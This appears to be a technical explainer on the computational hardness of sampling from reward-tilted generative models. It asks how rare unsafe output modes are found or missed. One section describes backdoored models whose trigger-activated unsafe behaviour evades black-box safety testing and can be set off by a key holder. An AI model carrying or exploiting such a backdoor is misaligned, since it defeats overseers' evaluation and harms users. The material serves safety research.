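# Sampling from reward-tilted distributions: when it is computationally hard, and what happens to rare unsafe modes

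## What a tilted distribution is, and why rare modes test a sampler

A generative model is a program that produces random outputs, some more probable than others. Language models produce text this way. Diffusion models produce images, protein structures and other continuous data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Users often want a model to favour certain outputs, such as valid proofs, images consistent with a blurred photograph, or replies that a reader would prefer. One way is to leave the model unchanged and multiply the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Statisticians call the result an exponentially tilted distribution. Drawing outputs from it is computationally easy in some cases and infeasible in others.

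The base model, written p, is the pre-trained model before any reweighting, and p(y) is the probability it gives to a complete output y. The reward r assigns a number r(y) to each complete output. A positive number β, the temperature, sets how much the reward counts. The tilted distribution p* is then

p*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the normalising constant Z is the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. If one output's reward is β higher than another's, the tilt multiplies its relative probability by e, about 2.7. A very large β leaves the base model almost unchanged. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-reward outputs that the base model can produce at all. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes both limits, though its β is the reciprocal of the one used here.

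*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) allows any non-negative weight τ(y), not just an exponential. If τ is 1 for outputs that satisfy some rule and 0 for the rest, the tilted distribution is the base model conditioned on the rule. For example, conditioning on a rule against swearing gives a dialogue system that never swears but otherwise talks as before.

### Where the exponential comes from

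The formula solves an optimisation problem, and the proof takes a few lines. It needs one definition. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, from a distribution q to p is

KL(q‖p) = sum over y of q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)).

The KL divergence, KL(q‖p), is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under q to its probability under p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are the same. Maximising E_q[r] − β KL(q‖p) finds the q that earns a high average reward, E_q[r], while staying close to the base model p.

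From the definition of the tilt, log p*(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Putting this into the divergence from q to p* gives

KL(q‖p*) = KL(q‖p) − E_q[r]/β + log Z,

and multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_q[r] − β KL(q‖p) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p*).

Only the last term on the right depends on q. It is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens only when q = p*. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, prove the result this way. The argument uses no calculus, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives a family of classical results from the same fact that KL cannot be negative. He also traces the formula's repeated discovery, from the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics to control theory in the 2000s, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and finally language-model fine-tuning, where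 by his account researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

That last use is the best known. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of texts, then adjust the language model to score well on it while penalising divergence from the starting point. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this failure distribution collapse. The penalty makes p* the target of training. By the identity above, any q falls short of the optimal penalised reward by exactly β KL(q‖p*), and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also states a form of this result. A training run that nearly maximises the penalised reward is therefore an approximate sampler for the tilt, and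 one can judge it as a sampler.

### A formula without a sampling method

Knowing p* up to a constant does not produce outputs from it. Z is a sum over every text the model could write. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 texts of 100 tokens each. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which studies a small model that writes children's stories, notes that Z often cannot be calculated exactly for long outputs, so it has to be estimated.

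Even a known Z would leave a second difficulty. A language model emits one token at a time, and the probability of a whole text is a product,

p(y) = p(y₁) p(y₂ | y₁) ⋯ p(y_H | y₁ … y_{H−1}),

where H, the horizon, is the number of steps. To sample from p* in the same manner, a program would need the tilted probability of each next token, and that depends on the rewards of all the texts that might follow. Suppose the reward goes to correct proofs. How much the tilt should favour a given first line depends on what share of its continuations end in a correct proof, and the reward is silent until the proof is finished. The missing quantity is the value function, the expected final weight of a partial output, and it is typically intractable too. Nor is there a general way around the problem: for some very simple rewards on a diffusion model, as Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering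 diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, proved, a fast sampler would also solve NP-hard problems, for which hardly anyone expects a fast algorithm.

How hard the task is depends on the sampler's access to the model. In the simplest setting, the sampler draws complete outputs from p and looks up the reward of each. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this setting because existing software can draw and score many outputs in parallel. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) also give the sampler the probability p(y) of each drawn output, and they measure its efficiency by the number of draws. Rohatgi and colleagues allow more access still, so that for any partial text their sampler can draw a next token, get that token's probability and query an estimate of the value function.

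Diffusion models instead provide scores. The score at a point is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density there. It points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, and its length measures how steeply the log density rises. A diffusion model supplies scores for noised versions of p, which are the distributions produced by shrinking outputs slightly and adding Gaussian noise. The theory usually assumes exact scores at every noise level. Real networks only approximate them, and Moitra and colleagues regard the effect of these errors on tilted sampling as largely an open question.

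### Coverage, Best-of-N and modes

With complete outputs and their rewards, one exact method is available whenever the weights have a known upper limit. Rejection sampling draws y from the base model and keeps it with probability exp(r(y)/β) divided by the largest value this weight can take. The outputs it keeps follow p* exactly, and the cost lies in the outputs it throws away. On average it keeps a fraction 1/C of its draws, where

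C = the largest value of p*(y)/p(y) over all y.

This number is the coverage, or coverage coefficient. The name is a little misleading, since a large value means that the base model covers the target badly. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, describe it informally as the number of responses one must draw to get a high reward by chance. If rewards lie between 0 and some R_max, then Z is at least 1 and C is at most exp(R_max/β), so halving the temperature squares this bound. Huang and colleagues use the same word for the average of the ratio under the target distribution, which can be far below the maximum.

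In practice people more often use Best-of-N, which draws N outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. It doesn't require β or Z, and the number of draws is fixed in advance. Its output distribution changes with N and need not resemble the tilted distribution at any chosen temperature.

A mode is a cluster of similar outputs, separated from other clusters by less probable outputs. Moitra and colleagues illustrate the tilt with a base distribution that has two equal bumps on a line, centred at −2 and 2, and a reward that falls with the squared distance from 2. Calculating the tilt from their numbers shows that the left bump's share of the probability falls from 50 per cent to about 11, and its centre moves from −2 to roughly −1.5. So the tilt shifts probability within a mode and also redistributes it between modes. A program that examines only the neighbourhood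 of its current point can carry out the shift within a mode, but getting the new shares right is harder because they depend on the total weight of each bump, including the one the program is not in.

Modes are less precisely defined for text, because how similar two texts are depends on what one cares about. For example, replies that give working instructions for a particular poison would count as one unsafe mode.

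### An unsafe mode at one in a million

Dorman and colleagues point out that newly trained language models often produce undesirable outputs, and that later training pushes these outputs into the tails of the distribution, where they are hard to see. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts the probabilities of interest between 10^-5 and 10^-9, a range it describes as out of reach for plain sampling, though large-scale use can make such events nearly certain.

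Suppose the base model gives an unsafe mode a total probability of 10^-6. With no tilt, a service that returned a hundred million outputs would return about a hundred from this mode. If the reward is 14β on the mode and zero everywhere else, the tilt multiplies the mode's weight by e^14, or about 1.2 million, which raises it from 10^-6 to about 1.2. The other outputs' total weight stays at about 1, so Z is about 2.2, and the tilted distribution gives the mode a probability of 1.2/2.2, or about 55%.

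A thousand draws from the base model have about a 0.1% chance of including an output from this mode. The other 99.9% of the time, any method that only selects or reweights among those draws returns nothing unsafe, although more than half of its outputs should come from the mode. The sample also gives no sign that the mode is missing, because every reward in it is zero and the natural estimate of Z, the average weight, is exactly 1 with no spread. If a run hits the mode once, the estimate is about 1,200. Averaged over many runs, the estimates give the correct value of 2.2, but almost no single run gives an estimate close to it.

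The coverage here is e^14/2.2, or about 546,000, and rejection sampling needs that many base draws for each output it keeps. Best-of-N crosses the correct value on its way from far too little to far too much:

| Base draws N | Chance that Best-of-N returns the unsafe mode |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 790,000 | 55% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% |

Missing the mode lowers the penalised reward from the derivation only slightly. The maximum is β log Z, here 0.79β, and the base model scores almost exactly zero. So a sampler that misses more than half of the target falls short by only 0.79β, even though the mode's reward is 14β above the rest. The target is also sensitive to the size of this advantage. With an advantage of 10β the mode would hold about 2% of the tilted distribution, and with 18β more than 98%.

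### What a guarantee in total variation leaves open

Theorems about samplers mostly guarantee that the output distribution is close to the target, often in total variation distance (TV). The TV between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event, which equals half the sum of |P(y) − Q(y)| over all outputs y. A sampler within TV 0.01 of p* must produce the mode above with a probability within one percentage point of the correct 55%, and no method that works from a thousand base draws can do that.

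If the reward advantage is only 4.6β, the guarantee no longer ensures that the mode appears. Since e^4.6 is about 100, the tilt now raises the mode's probability from 10^-6 to 10^-4. A sampler within TV 0.01 may give it any probability from zero to 0.0101, so the mode could never appear or could make up about one output in a hundred, which is a hundred times too many. Both extremes satisfy the theorem because TV limits absolute differences, and a small absolute difference can change a rare event's probability by a large factor. Guaranteeing this mode's probability to within 10% would require a TV of 10^-5. That is feasible for rejection sampling, whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, as Rohatgi and colleagues note. For other samplers, running time grows as a power of the accuracy.

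Kook and Zhang (2024), in *Rényi-infinity constrained sampling with d^3 membership queries*, rank the common measures of closeness from weakest to strongest: TV, KL, the Rényi divergences, and Rényi-infinity, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the sampler's probability and the target's. If that logarithm is at most 0.01, no event can be more than about 1% too frequent, which rules out the hundredfold excess. But the sampler could still miss the 10^-4 mode entirely. If it is otherwise perfect, everything else becomes more probable by a factor of only 1.0001, well within the bound. Ruling this out would also require a bound on the inverse ratio, the target's probability divided by the sampler's. Kook and Zhang's algorithm samples from uniform distributions on convex bodies and from Gaussians truncated to such bodies, which have no separate modes to miss.

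### Three ways to go wrong

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence that updates it. This interpretation separates specifying the target from sampling from it, and either can fail while the other succeeds. For rare modes, it also helps to separate two parts of sampling, finding the mode and returning it at the correct rate. In the example, best-of-N with a thousand draws almost never finds the mode. With five million draws it nearly always finds the mode, but then returns it 99% of the time instead of the 55% that the target assigns.

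Whether a sampler matches p* is a separate question from whether the reward is right about the mode, and if the reward is wrong, the more accurate sampler can do more harm. If the mode's reward of 14β is a mistake, and its outputs deserve no more than the ordinary reward of zero, then 55% of the outputs from an exact sampler for p* are harmful. Best-of-N with a thousand draws approximates p* poorly, but only 0.1% of its outputs are harmful.

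Such a mistake is easy to overlook. Huang and colleagues measure a reward model by its average squared error over outputs drawn from the base model. An error of 14β on one output in a million adds about 0.0002β² to that average, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of 0.014β. The reward model would look close to perfect by that measure, even though the unsafe mode would still hold more than half of the tilted distribution.

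## A language model that can only be sampled: the cost of finding a hidden output

Suppose the base model writes strings of 40 bits, and every bit is a fair coin flip. There are 2^40 possible strings, about 1.1 trillion, each with probability 2^-40. The reward gives one of them, the hidden string, a weight of 2^40 and gives every other string a weight of 1. The hidden string's reward r is therefore 27.7β, and all other rewards are zero. The hidden string contributes 2^-40 × 2^40 = 1 to the normalising constant Z, and the other strings together contribute almost exactly 1. So Z is almost exactly 2, and the tilted distribution puts about half its probability on the hidden string.

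Rejection sampling keeps the hidden string whenever it appears and keeps any other string with probability 2^-40. On each draw, the chance of stopping at the hidden string is 2^-40, and the chance of stopping at some other string is about the same. A run therefore takes about 2^39 (5.5 × 10^11) draws on average. At a thousand draws a second, one output takes about 17 years. Each extra bit doubles the average number of draws if the weight doubles to match. With 100 bits, a machine making a billion draws a second would need about 2 × 10^13 years.

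Even a cleverer algorithm learns nothing from the strings it rejects, because every reward is zero until it finds the hidden string. Suppose the algorithm can also choose which strings to look up, basing each choice on the earlier answers. Those answers are all the same until the first success, so its choices up to then form a list it could have written in advance. If the hidden string is chosen at random, a list of m strings contains it with probability m/2^40, and a final blind guess raises the chance of returning it to (m+1)/2^40. A sampler within TV 1/4 of the target must return the hidden string at least a quarter of the time, so it needs about 2^38 lookups, half as many as rejection sampling.

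A sampler that knew the value function, the expected final weight of a partial output, could draw an exact sample in 40 steps. The value is 3 for the correct first bit and 1 for the wrong one, so the sampler would choose the correct first bit three times in four. Rohatgi and colleagues describe the difference in terms of coverage, which can reach 2^H for whole sequences but stays at 2 or below for single tokens. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, count the calls for a closely related task, producing the one valid string of D bits from a uniform model. Rejection sampling takes D·2^D calls to the model on average, or 4.4 × 10^13 for 40 bits. A perfect verifier, which indicates whether a partial string can still become valid, reduces the average to 2D, or 80 for 40 bits.

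But someone has to supply the verifier or the value function. To learn by sampling that the correct first bit is worth 3 rather than 1, a program must complete it at random until it hits the hidden string, which takes about as many samples as the original search.

### Few reward labels, many samples

In the example a reward lookup costs about as much as a draw. In practice a reward label can cost far more, for instance when a person has to read the response. Foster and colleagues therefore count reward labels and calls to the model separately. In their setting a learner receives prompts, draws responses, buys labels for some of them, and must end up with a policy, meaning a rule for producing responses, whose penalised reward is within ε of the best possible. Each response y to a prompt x has a feature vector φ(x, y), a list of d numbers. The candidate policies are

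π_θ(y | x) proportional to p(y | x) exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β),

where ⟨θ, φ⟩ is a weighted sum of the features and θ holds the weights. These are called linear softmax policies. Each one tilts the base model by a reward that is linear in the features, and Foster and colleagues note that the class is rich enough to include a language model in which training changes only the last layer.

The learner starts without knowing the features or the base model's probabilities. It accesses the model through a sampling oracle, which returns one response and its features per call. The weak oracle samples only from the base model, while the strong oracle samples from π_θ for any θ the learner chooses.

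Few labels are enough to learn in this setting. An earlier method called XPO, which adds a bonus for exploration to the training objective, needs on the order of d²/ε² labels however poor the coverage is. Calls to the model are another matter. Foster and colleagues proved that their number must grow at least as

min{C, exp(R_max/β)},

where C is the coverage and R_max the range of the reward. That is their informal statement. The theorem itself sets R_max to 1 and, when d is at least β^-3, leaves the learner two options. It can buy at least one label for every eight possible responses, which is hopeless for text, or it can make on the order of min{C, exp(1/(2β))} calls. Since C can never exceed exp(R_max/β), the bound is essentially the coverage, apart from the factor of two in the exponent.

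The proof uses one prompt and one hidden response that the base model rarely produces. A tilted model π_θ is likely to produce it only if θ points in almost exactly the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. The alternative is to sample from the base model until the hidden response appears, which takes about C draws.

The bound holds even for the strong oracle, which is surprising because that oracle returns exact samples from any tilt the learner specifies. A learner who knew the reward could solve the sampling problem with a single call, so the theorem concerns the difficulty of finding out which tilt to request. Real language models offer only the weak oracle, so their users also face the difficulty of sampling from the tilt once they have learned the reward.

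Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to the bound using only the weak oracle. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and compares the features within each pair. It requests labels only when the difference points in a direction that the pairs collected so far do not cover. Having d features allows only a limited number of new directions, so the number of labels stays small even if the algorithm draws billions of pairs.

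The second phase fits a linear reward to the labels and samples from the corresponding tilt, setting the reward to zero wherever the collected pairs leave it uncertain. Without this truncation, a badly estimated reward could have far worse coverage than the true one, and rejection sampling would need too many model calls. The algorithm labels the new samples, refits the reward and repeats. The number of labels grows as d² and does not depend on C. The number of model calls is C times a polynomial in the other quantities.

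The finished policy is a rejection sampler, so each response takes about C further draws from the base model. SpannerSampling saves labels, which may well be the expensive part, but it doesn't reduce the number of draws needed to produce a hidden output.

Foster and colleagues proved a result that limits how far training the model to explore can avoid these extra draws. They call an algorithm proper if every response it sends for labelling comes from some π_θ in the class. XPO is proper, and so is any method that chooses its next policy from the class by minimising a loss. Under the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time, no proper algorithm can combine a polynomial number of labels with a running time polynomial in d, 1/ε and exp(1/β). SpannerSampling achieves both by exploring with truncated policies that lie outside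 the class.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the features. Responses correspond to clauses, and the best θ corresponds to an assignment of true and false that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Any π_θ almost always returns a useless empty response unless θ already satisfies a large share of the clauses, and finding such a θ means solving a puzzle that likely has no fast solution method. The theorem rules out a general guarantee like SpannerSampling's, but it does not show that training fails on ordinary tasks.

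### A reward that changes gradually

The hidden string gets all its weight at the last bit. Zhu and Lu (2026) showed in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that building up the reward over many steps does not by itself make a hidden output easy to find.

Here T is the number of generation steps, called H above. The sampler can draw a next token from the base model after any partial output. It can also look up V̂, a positive function on partial outputs that equals the weight τ on complete ones. Each step can multiply or divide V̂ by at most a constant L, but V̂ need not predict the final weight. Any sampler that gets within total variation distance 1/3 of the target on every such problem needs time of order L^(2T/3) in the worst case.

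The proof imposes a "no-guess" constraint, under which the sampler may return an output only if it has queried the model at every prefix of that output. This barely limits the sampler, because a blind guess would almost never succeed in the proof's hard cases.

Suppose the alphabet has L symbols, the base model is uniform, and outputs have length T = 3m. Let u be a hidden prefix of length 2m. For the first 2m steps, V̂ equals 1 everywhere, so it gives no information about u. Each of the remaining m steps multiplies V̂ by L if the output began with u and divides it by L otherwise. The L^m outputs that begin with u each have weight L^m, for a total of L^(2m). The other outputs, nearly L^(3m) of them, each have weight L^-m, for a total slightly less than L^(2m). An output drawn from the tilted distribution therefore begins with u with probability just over one half.

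A sampler within TV 1/3 of this target must return such an output with probability above 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, whatever u is. By Yao's principle, if a randomised algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1/6 on every problem in a family, then some deterministic algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1/6 on a problem drawn at random from the family. So let u be random and the algorithm deterministic. Until the algorithm looks beyond u, its lookups return the same answers whatever u is, so the prefixes it tries form a fixed list. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of Q tries succeeds is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is at most Q/L^(2m). Hence Q must be at least L^(2m)/6, which is L^(2T/3)/6. Q has to include lookups of V̂ as well as draws from the model, because if lookups didn't count, a sampler could find u by scanning V̂ without drawing anything.

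The two-thirds arises because a longer hidden prefix is harder to find but leaves fewer steps in which its weight can grow. If the prefix has length k, the outputs that begin with it have total weight L^(2(T−k)) and the rest have about L^k, and the two balance at k = 2T/3. With L = 2 and T = 60, the hidden prefix has 40 bits and the bound is about 1.8 × 10^11 tries, although no single step changes the weight by more than a factor of two. Zhu and Lu also have a bound for a V̂ that is close to its own average one step ahead, where the base of the exponential falls from L towards 1.

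### Limits on queries and limits on computation

The results for the hidden string and the hidden prefix are bounds on the number of queries. They hold unconditionally, even for a computer of unlimited speed, because the algorithm lacks information. Their weakness is the assumption that the algorithm cannot look inside the model or the reward. If the reward is a program containing the line "if y equals this string, return 27.7β", anyone who reads the program can see the hidden string.

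Complexity-theoretic bounds apply even when the algorithm has a full description of the problem, so it cannot avoid them by reading the code. They show that solving the problem quickly would also solve another problem that experts believe to be infeasible, and they depend on that belief. The result on proper exploration is of this type.

Botta and colleagues prove one bound of each kind for the same task, which is to produce any string that satisfies a rule and that the base model could have written. This task is easier than sampling from the tilt because the strings need not appear at the right rates, so a bound for it also applies to sampling.

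In their query bound, the rule is that a string of D bits must contain an even number of ones. The base model flips fair coins for the first D − 1 bits, then chooses the last bit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret prefix, where it makes the number even. Only one string satisfies the rule and has positive probability, and finding it takes on the order of 2^(D−1) queries. The reward is simple and known, so the difficulty comes from not knowing which prefix changes the base model's next-token probability. Botta and colleagues think this obstacle could plausibly arise in practice, because language models often behave unpredictably in the tails of their distributions. For unsafe outputs it may be the more realistic of the two arrangements, because a developer can have an excellent detector of harmful text and still not know which unusual opening makes the model produce it.

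The complexity bound uses a base model whose distribution is fully known, for example fair coin flips. The rule gives D whole numbers and a target sum, and a string is valid if the numbers at its 1-positions add up to the target. This is a version of the knapsack problem. Checking a string takes a few additions, but finding a valid one is NP-hard. The search needs no queries to the model, yet it is still infeasible when the numbers have many digits, unless P = NP.

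A reward can also combine both obstacles. Suppose its code stores only a cryptographic hash of the hidden string, a value that is easy to compute from the string but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse if the string is long and random. The program can check whether an output matches the string, but a person reading the code cannot work out the string.

### Easy to write, hard to continue

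A language model writes from left to right, which creates a separate difficulty. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) study sequential samplers, which are chains of small randomised circuits that each produce the next token from the tokens before it. A stateless sampler passes on only the visible text. An ordinary language model with fixed parameters is stateless in this sense, because anything it stores between steps can be recomputed from the prompt and the text so far.

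An ordinary program can easily produce texts that consist of a large number followed by its prime factors. It chooses the primes, multiplies them, and prints the product before the primes. A stateless left-to-right sampler has to print the product first and then find the factors from the product alone. If an efficient sampler of this kind existed, anyone could factor a number of the same sort by giving it to the sampler as the opening text. No efficient way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers is publicly known, and much of today's encryption depends on there being none. So a program can generate whole strings efficiently even when no efficient way to continue from a prefix is known. Arnon and colleagues credit the example to earlier work by Wu in 2023.

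They generalise it to any one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The texts are now f(X) followed by X, where X is a random string of n bits. When a stateless sampler is given f(X) as its opening, let q be the probability that it continues with a string that f maps to f(X). In correct texts this always happens. Checking whether it happens cannot increase the KL divergence between the correct distribution and the sampler's, so the sampler's KL error is at least log₂(1/q) bits. The error of every efficient stateless sampler must therefore exceed log₂ n bits, because otherwise q would be at least 1/n and f would not be one-way.

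The obstacle disappears if the sampler can write the factors first and then insert their product in front of them. Private memory also removes it, because the sampler can choose the primes in advance and store them. But a small memory adds little. Arnon and colleagues show that a stateless sampler can imitate one with k bits of memory by using a circuit roughly 2^k times larger, so ten bits reduce the circuit size by at most a factor of about a thousand. A model that works out the factors in a hidden scratchpad before it answers has much more memory than this, and the theorem does not restrict it.

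A tilted distribution can be easy to sample even when its value function is infeasible to compute. Suppose the base model writes three random numbers, and the weight is 1 if the second and third are primes whose product is the first, and 0 otherwise. A short program can sample the tilted distribution exactly. But after the first number, the value function is positive only for digits that begin a correct factor, so anyone who could compute it could factor the number. A proof that the value function is intractable therefore rules out exact sampling one token at a time in the order the base model writes them, but some other method might still sample the same distribution quickly.

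### Rewards that leave clues

All of these are worst cases, built so that partial success gets no reward. Few rewards that people use are like that. An almost correct program often passes some of its tests, and a slightly rude reply usually scores between a polite one and an abusive one.

Coverage is a lower bound on the computation needed for sampling only if there is no better way to find the right output than to wait for the base model to produce it. Suppose that in the 40-bit example, instead of one jump in weight, every bit that agrees with the hidden string multiplies the weight by 57. The hidden string still has about half the tilted probability, since (57/58)^40 is about 0.5, and the coverage is still about 5.5 × 10^11. But a program can now find the hidden string with 41 reward lookups, by starting from any string and flipping its bits one at a time to see whether the reward rises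 or falls. It can then produce exact samples by setting each bit to match the hidden string with probability 57/58. Rejection sampling still needs half a trillion draws because it doesn't use these comparisons.

Foster and colleagues give a multi-step version of their algorithm for text. It runs in time polynomial in token-level coverage, rather than whole-sequence coverage, if the best policy itself chooses each token with a linear softmax rule. This is a strong assumption because the features of a partial response must encode how much the tilt favours each next token, which is exactly the information missing in the hidden-string problem. They also cite evidence that existing models often have good coverage on tasks of interest, in which case even plain sampling is feasible.

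*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) uses clues of this sort for real text. The goal is for a model's output to satisfy a verifier, a neural network that scores a complete text for toxicity, sentiment or topic. Conditioning exactly on the verifier is intractable, so the method estimates how likely each candidate next token is to lead to a text that passes, and adjusts the token's probability accordingly. To make this estimate, it drafts a rough continuation for each likely next token and computes the verifier's gradient there, which indicates how the score would change if the words changed slightly. It then combines the gradient with the average embedding (a numerical summary) of similar continuations. More than 95% of the resulting texts satisfied the verifier, with no loss of fluency as measured by perplexity.

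This is good evidence that the worst case is a poor predictor of how hard it is to sample for common attributes such as toxicity, but it is weaker evidence about rare modes. A sampler could produce fluent text that always passes the verifier, yet return only one of several kinds of acceptable text, and neither measurement would reveal this. The method also depends on the score changing smoothly near the text it examines. If the reward is flat except at one hidden string, the gradient is zero and the adjusted probabilities are the same as the base model's.

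### An unsafe mode without clues

Most harmful text probably leaves clues, because it resembles other harmful text that a classifier has seen. The main exception is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only after a particular trigger. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses a model that is indistinguishable from a safe one except on trigger inputs, which have probability ε in testing. Here the prompt is rare rather than the reply, but the arithmetic is the same. A tester who draws inputs at random needs 1/ε of them on average to see the behaviour once, and ln(1/η)/ε to see it with probability 1 − η. If the trigger has probability one in a million, seeing the behaviour with 95% probability takes about three million tests.

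Choosing the tests adaptively doesn't change this. Srivastava selects the triggers with a random hash function, so every new input has probability ε of being a trigger, whatever the earlier tests showed. After m tests, the chance of having found one is at most mε. Because these triggers are scattered at random, they are as rare in use as in testing. For triggers that are rare in testing but common in use, his construction needs someone who holds a secret key. Under a cryptographic assumption, that person can set off the unsafe behaviour at will, while a tester with realistic computing power and no key has at most a negligible advantage in telling the model from a safe one.

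Access to the model's internals can help. Srivastava calculates how many samples a tester needs to estimate the risk with a probe, a detector that reads the network's internal state. The number depends on the probe's quality and the accuracy required, not on ε. However, the probe must recognise the trigger better than chance, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Estimating a risk of 20% to within a few points is feasible, but measuring a risk of one in a million would take trillions of samples.

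If other outputs and their rewards give no clues to an unsafe mode, a tilted sampler is very unlikely to find it until the number of model calls approaches one over the mode's base probability. This applies to sequential Monte Carlo and Markov chains as well as rejection sampling, if they can use only samples and rewards. A sampler with a practical compute budget will nearly always miss the 40-bit hidden string, which protects each user if the string is harmful.

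That protection is weaker when a model has many users. A service that answers a hundred million requests with a thousand draws each makes 10^11 draws in total, and has about a 9% chance of drawing the string at least once. A tester who makes a million draws before release has a chance of less than one in a million. A user who already knows the string, or the prompt that triggers it, doesn't have to search.

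## A diffusion model with a quadratic reward: where the border between easy and hard runs

In the hidden-string problems the sampler lacked information. Moitra and colleagues consider a sampler that lacks none. The base model p is a diffusion model, an output x is a list of d real numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and the sampler can look up the exact score at any point and any noise level. The reward is a known formula of second degree,

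r(x) = xᵀAx + b·x,

where the matrix A holds the coefficients of the squares and products, and the vector b holds those of the linear terms. The temperature only rescales these coefficients, so take β = 1, which makes the target p*(x) proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)).

Quadratic rewards arise when someone reconstructs an image from measurements. If a scanner records an image x as y = Mx plus Gaussian noise of variance s², the distribution of x given y is the base model tilted by −‖Mx − y‖²/(2s²), which is quadratic in x. Statisticians call drawing from this distribution posterior sampling. Its uses include deblurring, filling in missing parts of a picture and MRI reconstruction.

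Whether a fast sampler exists depends mainly on the sign of the squared terms and the rank of A, which is the number of independent directions in which the reward varies.

### Linear rewards

An ordinary diffusion sampler for p* needs the scores of the noised versions of p*, but the model supplies those of the noised versions of p. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the difference as a single correction term. Practical methods approximate this term, and *Are we really tilting?* (2026) traces some failures of image generators to these approximations. For a linear reward, r(x) = v·x, no approximation is needed.

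Noising turns a clean output y into ty + σZ, where Z is standard Gaussian noise and t = √(1 − σ²). The density of the noised tilt at a point x is therefore proportional to a sum, over all clean outputs y, of

p(y) exp(v·y − ‖x − ty‖²/(2σ²)).

Completing the square rewrites the exponent as

v·x/t − ‖(x + σ²v/t) − ty‖²/(2σ²) + a constant.

The first term does not involve y, so it comes out of the sum. What remains in the sum is the noised density of the base model at the shifted point x + σ²v/t. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

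tilted score at x = v/t + base score at (x + σ²v/t).

One lookup in the base model therefore gives one exact score of the tilted distribution, and the standard sampler runs as usual. Moitra and colleagues proved that the running time is polynomial in d, the accuracy and the size of the outputs. In their May 2026 paper, they remark that earlier authors seem to have overlooked this result, though they find it implicit in work from 2025.

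This running time does not depend on coverage. For example, suppose the unsafe mode has probability 10^-6 and is at x = 1, all other outputs are at x = 0, and the reward is 14x. As before, the tilt gives the mode a probability of 55%, and rejection sampling needs about 546,000 base draws per output. With the shifted scores, the diffusion sampler needs only one run per output. This works because the score at a noisy point depends on every clean output that could have led there, including the rare ones, and the shift multiplies the rare mode's influence on the score by exactly e^14.

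The guarantee is in Wasserstein-2 distance (W₂) rather than TV. W₂ is the smallest possible root-mean-square distance between paired samples, one from the sampler and one from the target. Small displacements add little to W₂, but like TV, it can be small even when the sampler misses a rare mode. If a mode has probability 10^-4 under the target and lies at distance 1 from everything else, a sampler that never produces it can still be within W₂ = 0.01 of the target.

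### One squared term and a puzzle about weights

Now suppose the reward is −c(w·x)², which penalises outputs whose weighted sum w·x is far from zero. The matrix A has rank one, so the reward varies in only one direction. Moitra and colleagues proved that no general algorithm can sample from distributions tilted by such rewards in time polynomial in d and the size of the outputs, unless a widely held belief about computation is false.

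The proof uses PARTITION, which is on Richard Karp's 1972 list of hard problems. The task is to decide whether d given whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. If w is the vector of these numbers, this is the same as deciding whether w·x = 0 for some vector x of signs, where +1 puts a number in the first group and −1 puts it in the second.

The base model is uniform over the 2^d sign patterns, which are the corners of a d-dimensional cube. Its coordinates are independent coin flips, so anyone can compute its scores without a neural network. Coordinate i of the score is

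(t tanh(t xᵢ/σ²) − xᵢ)/σ².

The reward is −(d + 5)(w·x)². For the weights (1, 2, 3), d is 3 and the reward is −8(w·x)². The eight patterns come in pairs, because reversing every sign changes only the sign of the sum:

| Signs given to 1, 2 and 3 | w·x | Weight of each pattern |
|---|---|---|
| + + − and − − + | 0 | 1 |
| + − + and − + − | 2 and −2 | 1.3 × 10^-14 |
| − + + and + − − | 4 and −4 | 2.6 × 10^-56 |
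| + + + and − − − | 6 and −6 | 8 × 10^-126 |

The two balanced patterns, which correspond to 1 + 2 = 3, each have almost exactly half of the probability under the tilted distribution. All the other patterns together have about 10^-14, so a single sample almost certainly solves the puzzle.

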